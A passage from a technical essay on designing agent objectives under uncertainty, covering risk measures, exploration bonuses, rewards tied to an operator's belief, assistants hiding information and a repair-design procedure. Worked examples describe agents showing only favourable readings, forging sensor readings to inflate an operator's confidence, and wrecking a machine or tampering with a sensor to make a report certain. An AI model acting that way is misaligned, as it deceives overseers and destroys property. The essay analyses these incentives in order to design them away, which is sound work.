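| The machine's state after each reading, averaged over readings | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The possible readings, with ordinary expected reward after each | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| The final outcome, seen from the start | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The same penalty can therefore make an agent seek a reading, avoid it or be indifferent to it.

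*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses the version in the second row, stated for costs rather than rewards. Its planner calculates the ordinary expected cost within each belief, then focuses on the worst beliefs it might reach. In the paper's example, an action leads to its worst belief with probability 0.01, and a planner set to consider the worst 1% judges the action by that belief alone. This sensibly protects against getting into a bad position, but it counts bad news as a loss even when the news changes nothing.

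Such an agent may still accept a useful reading. If it can decide on a repair after the reading, and earns 1 for the right decision, the reading raises its objective from 0.8 to about 0.83.

The version in the last row can make the agent change its plans, although it seems neutral. Suppose the agent can exchange the machine for a certain reward of 0.2 after the reading. Before the reading, a plan to keep the machine whatever the sensor reads is worth 0.6, and a plan to exchange it after "faulty" is worth only 0.544. But once the agent has seen "faulty", its belief is 0.308 and the worst half of its outcomes contains only faulty machines. Keeping the machine is now worth 0 to the agent, so it takes the 0.2. An agent that foresees this and can't commit to its original plan will refuse the free reading to protect that plan.

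Wakker, in *Nonexpected Utility*, connects refusals like this one to the *independence axiom*, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. The agent violates the axiom because it prefers the certain 0.2 to keeping the machine after "faulty", but reverses that preference when the same choice is part of a larger gamble.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* reports that applying the rule at every stage, as in the third row, does give plans that the agent will stick to. The price is an aversion to idle information. A designer might hope to find some risk measure that gives consistent plans and also depends only on the probabilities of the final outcomes, so that the timing of news doesn't matter. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic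 Risk Measures*, discuss a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer which shows that, under mild conditions, only one family qualifies. In terms of rewards it is

−(1/γ) ln E[e^(−γr)]

where E is the expected value, r is the total reward, and γ sets how cautious the agent is. With γ = 1 and a starting belief of 0.5, this objective is 0.380 without a reading. It is also 0.380 with one, provided the agent combines the two possible results by the same formula. If the agent takes an ordinary average of the two instead, the objective rises to 0.453 and the reading becomes attractive again.

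This formula ranks plans exactly as expected utility does with utility −e^(−γr). So a designer who wants a cautious agent with consistent plans and no interest in idle news ends up with a version of the second objective in the first table. Beiglböck and colleagues consider indifference to timing a strong requirement, since a risk that resolves early may differ from one that resolves late. They show that many more consistent measures are available if the measure may depend on when information arrives.

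### Bonuses for being uncertain

An objective that adds the standard deviation to the mean can encourage an agent to explore. Planning perfectly around everything an agent might learn is usually too hard to compute, so *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) adds a reward bonus proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's belief about its environment. The agent then tries things it knows little about.

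Suppose an old machine earns 0.6 on every run, and a new one earns either 1 on every run or 0 on every run, with equal probability. The agent scores each machine by its expected next payoff plus a bonus equal to the standard deviation of that payoff. The new machine scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and the old one 0.6, so an agent that considers only the next run picks the new one. If it then sees the payoff, it is no longer uncertain and the bonus drops to zero. It stays with the new machine if the payoff was 1 and returns to the old one if it was 0.

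Now suppose the agent plans ten runs ahead and can choose whether to look at the counter that records its payoffs. If it looks after the first run, each of the other nine runs earns 0.8 on average. If it never looks, it can run the new machine ten times and receive the full bonus every time.

| Plan for ten runs | Total with bonus | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Look after the first run | 8.2 | 7.7 |
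| Never look | 10 | 5 |

The agent that plans ahead leaves the counter covered because the bonus is concave in its belief, so each observation could reduce later bonuses. The short-sighted agent explores only because it ignores this effect and normally receives observations without asking for them. If it had to decide whether to look at the counter, its rule would give it no reason to look.

A more patient agent is therefore not necessarily more curious. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines several rewards proposed to make agents seek knowledge. In one environment, agents that maximize some of these rewards exactly fail to inspect what they should, and bringing the discount factor closer to 1 doesn't help. This finding concerns exact optimization, and the approximate planners used in practice may do better. The paper also considers rewards for how far the agent's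 belief moves. These rewards give nothing for random observations unrelated to the world, so they don't draw the agent to noise.

### Rewarding someone else's belief

An agent's reward may also depend on what an operator believes. The average-belief rule then gives much less protection, because the agent may know things the operator doesn't.

Suppose the agent knows whether the machine is sound and has a linear reward equal to the probability that the operator gives to "sound", which starts at 0.5. Showing the operator a reading moves that probability, on average, to 0.82 if the machine is sound and to 0.18 if it is faulty. The agent therefore shows the reading only when the machine is sound. An operator who doesn't suspect this stays at 0.5 when no reading appears, so the average probability across sound and faulty machines is 0.66. An operator who knows the agent's policy treats a missing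 reading as proof of a fault, and the average returns to 0.5. So a linear reward is neutral only if the other person understands how the agent chooses what to show.

Rewarding the operator's certainty is no safer. If the agent can forge three "sound" readings, an operator who trusts the display assigns probability 0.9986 to the machine being sound, whatever its actual condition. The entropy of that belief is only 0.015 bits. Scoring the operator's belief against the truth removes this incentive to forge readings. With the logarithmic score, the forgery earns an average of −4.76 bits if half the machines are faulty, while showing one honest reading earns −0.47 bits.

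A cautious operator can also require the agent to pass on more detail. Chen's paper on persuasion mentions a regulator who decides whether to allow the release of an AI model. Suppose the regulator judges a release by the average of the worst half of its outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and can reject it for a guaranteed payoff of 0.45. One report shows that the release will be worth exactly 0.5, and another shows that it will be worth 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The worst half averages 0.5 in both cases, so the regulator approves after either report. Now suppose the two reports are equally likely and the developer replaces both with the message "approve". The worst half then averages only 0.375, so the regulator rejects the release. Chen proves that a sender can avoid this by adding to each recommendation which of the linear functions that make up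 CVaR applies.

### Assistants that hide information from the person they help

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that an assistant that wants exactly what the human wants should still sometimes hide information. In their model, a human and an assistant each see part of the world and have the same reward, but only the human knows exactly what that reward is. An assistant's action *interferes* with observations if another action would have the same effects and give the human an observation that is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

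In some cases the assistant does better by revealing more. In one example, it tries to install software on a computer that keeps no log by default, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment has an expected reward of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant turns on logging, the human runs the experiment only after a success and earns 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on training from human feedback, which found an incentive to hide error messages. They also prove that if the assistant has no information the human lacks, it never needs to interfere with what the human observes.

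It may need to if it does have private knowledge. In another example, the human asks for a list of available software versions and installs one of them. Only the assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system, and it can only remove items from the list. Its best option is to remove every incompatible version. If four versions are available and one is compatible, this raises the human's chance of success from 1/4 to 1.

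This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts a Bayesian who can act on it. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of its separate actions. Removing a version destroys information if the human knows nothing about why the assistant removed it. But if the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they learn more from the shortened list than they would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can add noise to what they see and behave as before, so the pair loses nothing. With a good enough channel for messages, the assistant doesn't need to hide items at all, although Emmons and colleagues point out that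 messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

The theorem assumes that the human responds in the best possible way. Emmons and colleagues give two examples of what happens otherwise:

- A human picks a computer for a job, and the assistant will later have to pick one on the human's behalf. The assistant makes a choice between two similar machines look like a choice between different types, to find out which type the human prefers. A human who simply picks the better-looking option reveals that preference. The assistant has no need for this trick if the human can state the preference directly.
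- A human must choose between two command options. One is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only the better option, which is then worth 4 on average. The human makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value.

Curvature explains the second example. In Emmons and colleagues' model of human error, a person who compares an option worth x with one worth 0 earns x / (1 + e^(−x)) on average. This curve is convex near zero and concave above about 2.4. The human earns 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, the average of 0.73 and 6.99. The reward is an ordinary state reward, but the human's errors make part of the value function concave.

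A designer who rewarded the human's knowledge to prevent hiding would make this case worse. The manual removes one more bit of uncertainty than the summary, so a bonus above about 0.066 per bit would make the assistant show the manual, which would lower the human's average payoff.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two qualities, one that only the human could see and one that the assistant might see, and the assistant could hide products. When the assistant had no private observations, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The more it could see, the more products it was worth hiding. If the human chooses almost at random and the assistant can see two of the five qualities that might be visible to it, hiding all but the most promising product raises the average payoff from 1.0 to about 1.21. With a more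 rational human, hiding that many products loses more value, because it also prevents the human from using what they know about the hidden products.

None of these assistants receives a reward for anyone's belief. Hiding information is therefore poor evidence that an agent has a concave belief reward.

### When to keep the objective linear

The best default is an ordinary state reward, with a concave utility over outcomes if the designer wants caution. An agent that plans well will then seek information exactly when it is useful, without the designer having to set a weight on information. It also gains nothing from certainty itself, so it has no reason to wreck a machine just to make it predictable. But the designer has to include every decision that the information could improve, and the agent has to be able to plan far enough ahead to take those decisions into account.

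A convex term can help an agent whose planner would not otherwise seek information. Wei describes a popular shortcut in which the planner assumes that it will see the true state at the next step. Such a planner never acts to gather information, because it expects to learn the state anyway. Some older planners compensate by switching between pursuing reward and reducing entropy, depending on how uncertain the agent is about the state.

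The size of the bonus term matters. Suppose the repair decision earns 1 if it is right, each reading subtracts 0.02, and the planner considers only one reading at a time. Without a bonus, it stops too early at a belief of 0.9 because, as in the earlier repair example, a first reading is useful only if a second can follow. At 0.988 it should stop, because the chance of a wrong decision is only 0.012, and removing that chance would add less than the 0.02 a reading subtracts. A reading removes 0.211 bits of entropy at 0.9 and 0.030 bits at 0.988. The bonus must therefore be at least 0.095 per bit for the planner to take a reading at 0.9, and at most 0.66 per bit for it to stop at 0.988.

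For an agent that plans well, the best argument for a convex term is still the one Araya-López and colleagues originally gave, which is that other people may later use the knowledge in ways the designer can't list.

The reason to use a concave term is privacy. Molloy and Nair mention networked control systems that must not expose people's data, and robots that must move without revealing where they have been. Their objective adds β times an entropy to the running costs, and the system minimizes the total. A positive β makes the system reveal its path, a negative β makes it hide the path, and a β of zero leaves only the costs. If the agent can keep its records secure, the designer should reward the outsider's uncertainty instead of the agent's, which leaves the agent free to gather information.

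### A procedure for the designer

Suppose an agent inspects a machine overnight and a repair crew arrives in the morning. The designer can work through five choices.

1. *Whose belief matters?* If the agent makes the repairs itself, a state reward is enough. Here the crew will act on the agent's report, so the report matters, and the designer should score it against what the crew finds when it opens the machine. Rewarding the crew's confidence would give the agent a reason to sound surer than it is.

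2. *Which curvature?* If the designer knows that the crew will either repair the machine or leave it, the agent can receive the crew's own payoff for the right decision, which gives a V-shaped reward. If the crew's decisions are unknown, a smooth convex score such as the squared-error score is better, because every improvement in the report then counts for something. A concave term belongs here only if someone could use the agent's knowledge to do harm. The designer should then calculate the objective with and without a free reading, from several starting beliefs, since a reward that bends both ways can look harmless at any one of them.

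3. *Level or change?* The crew comes once, so the agent should receive its score once, for the report it leaves. If the crew might arrive at any hour, a score at every hour is appropriate. Payments for changes in certainty are useful mainly for speeding up learning, and the designer has to check how they add up. Molloy and Nair show that one total objective can be split into rewards for each step in two ways, with opposite curvatures, so the shape of a single step's reward may be misleading.

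4. *What weight?* The weight should come from what the information is worth to the crew. No single price per bit of entropy is right, because in the earlier repair decision a reading was worth a lot at a belief of 0.5 and nothing at 0.9. If the right decision is worth 100 to the crew, rewarding the agent with 100 for a correct report avoids the problem.

5. *Which other routes to certainty are open?* The designer should list the ways in which the agent could become certain, or seem certain, without looking. It might break the machine, tamper with the sensor or alter its own estimates. Suppose a sound machine is worth V and the sensor has just read "faulty". The agent expects 90 for its report and 0.1V for the machine. If it wrecks the machine, its report is sure to be right and earns 100, so it will do this unless V is above 100. As before, asking about the machine's condition when the agent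 arrived removes this incentive, provided the crew can still establish it.
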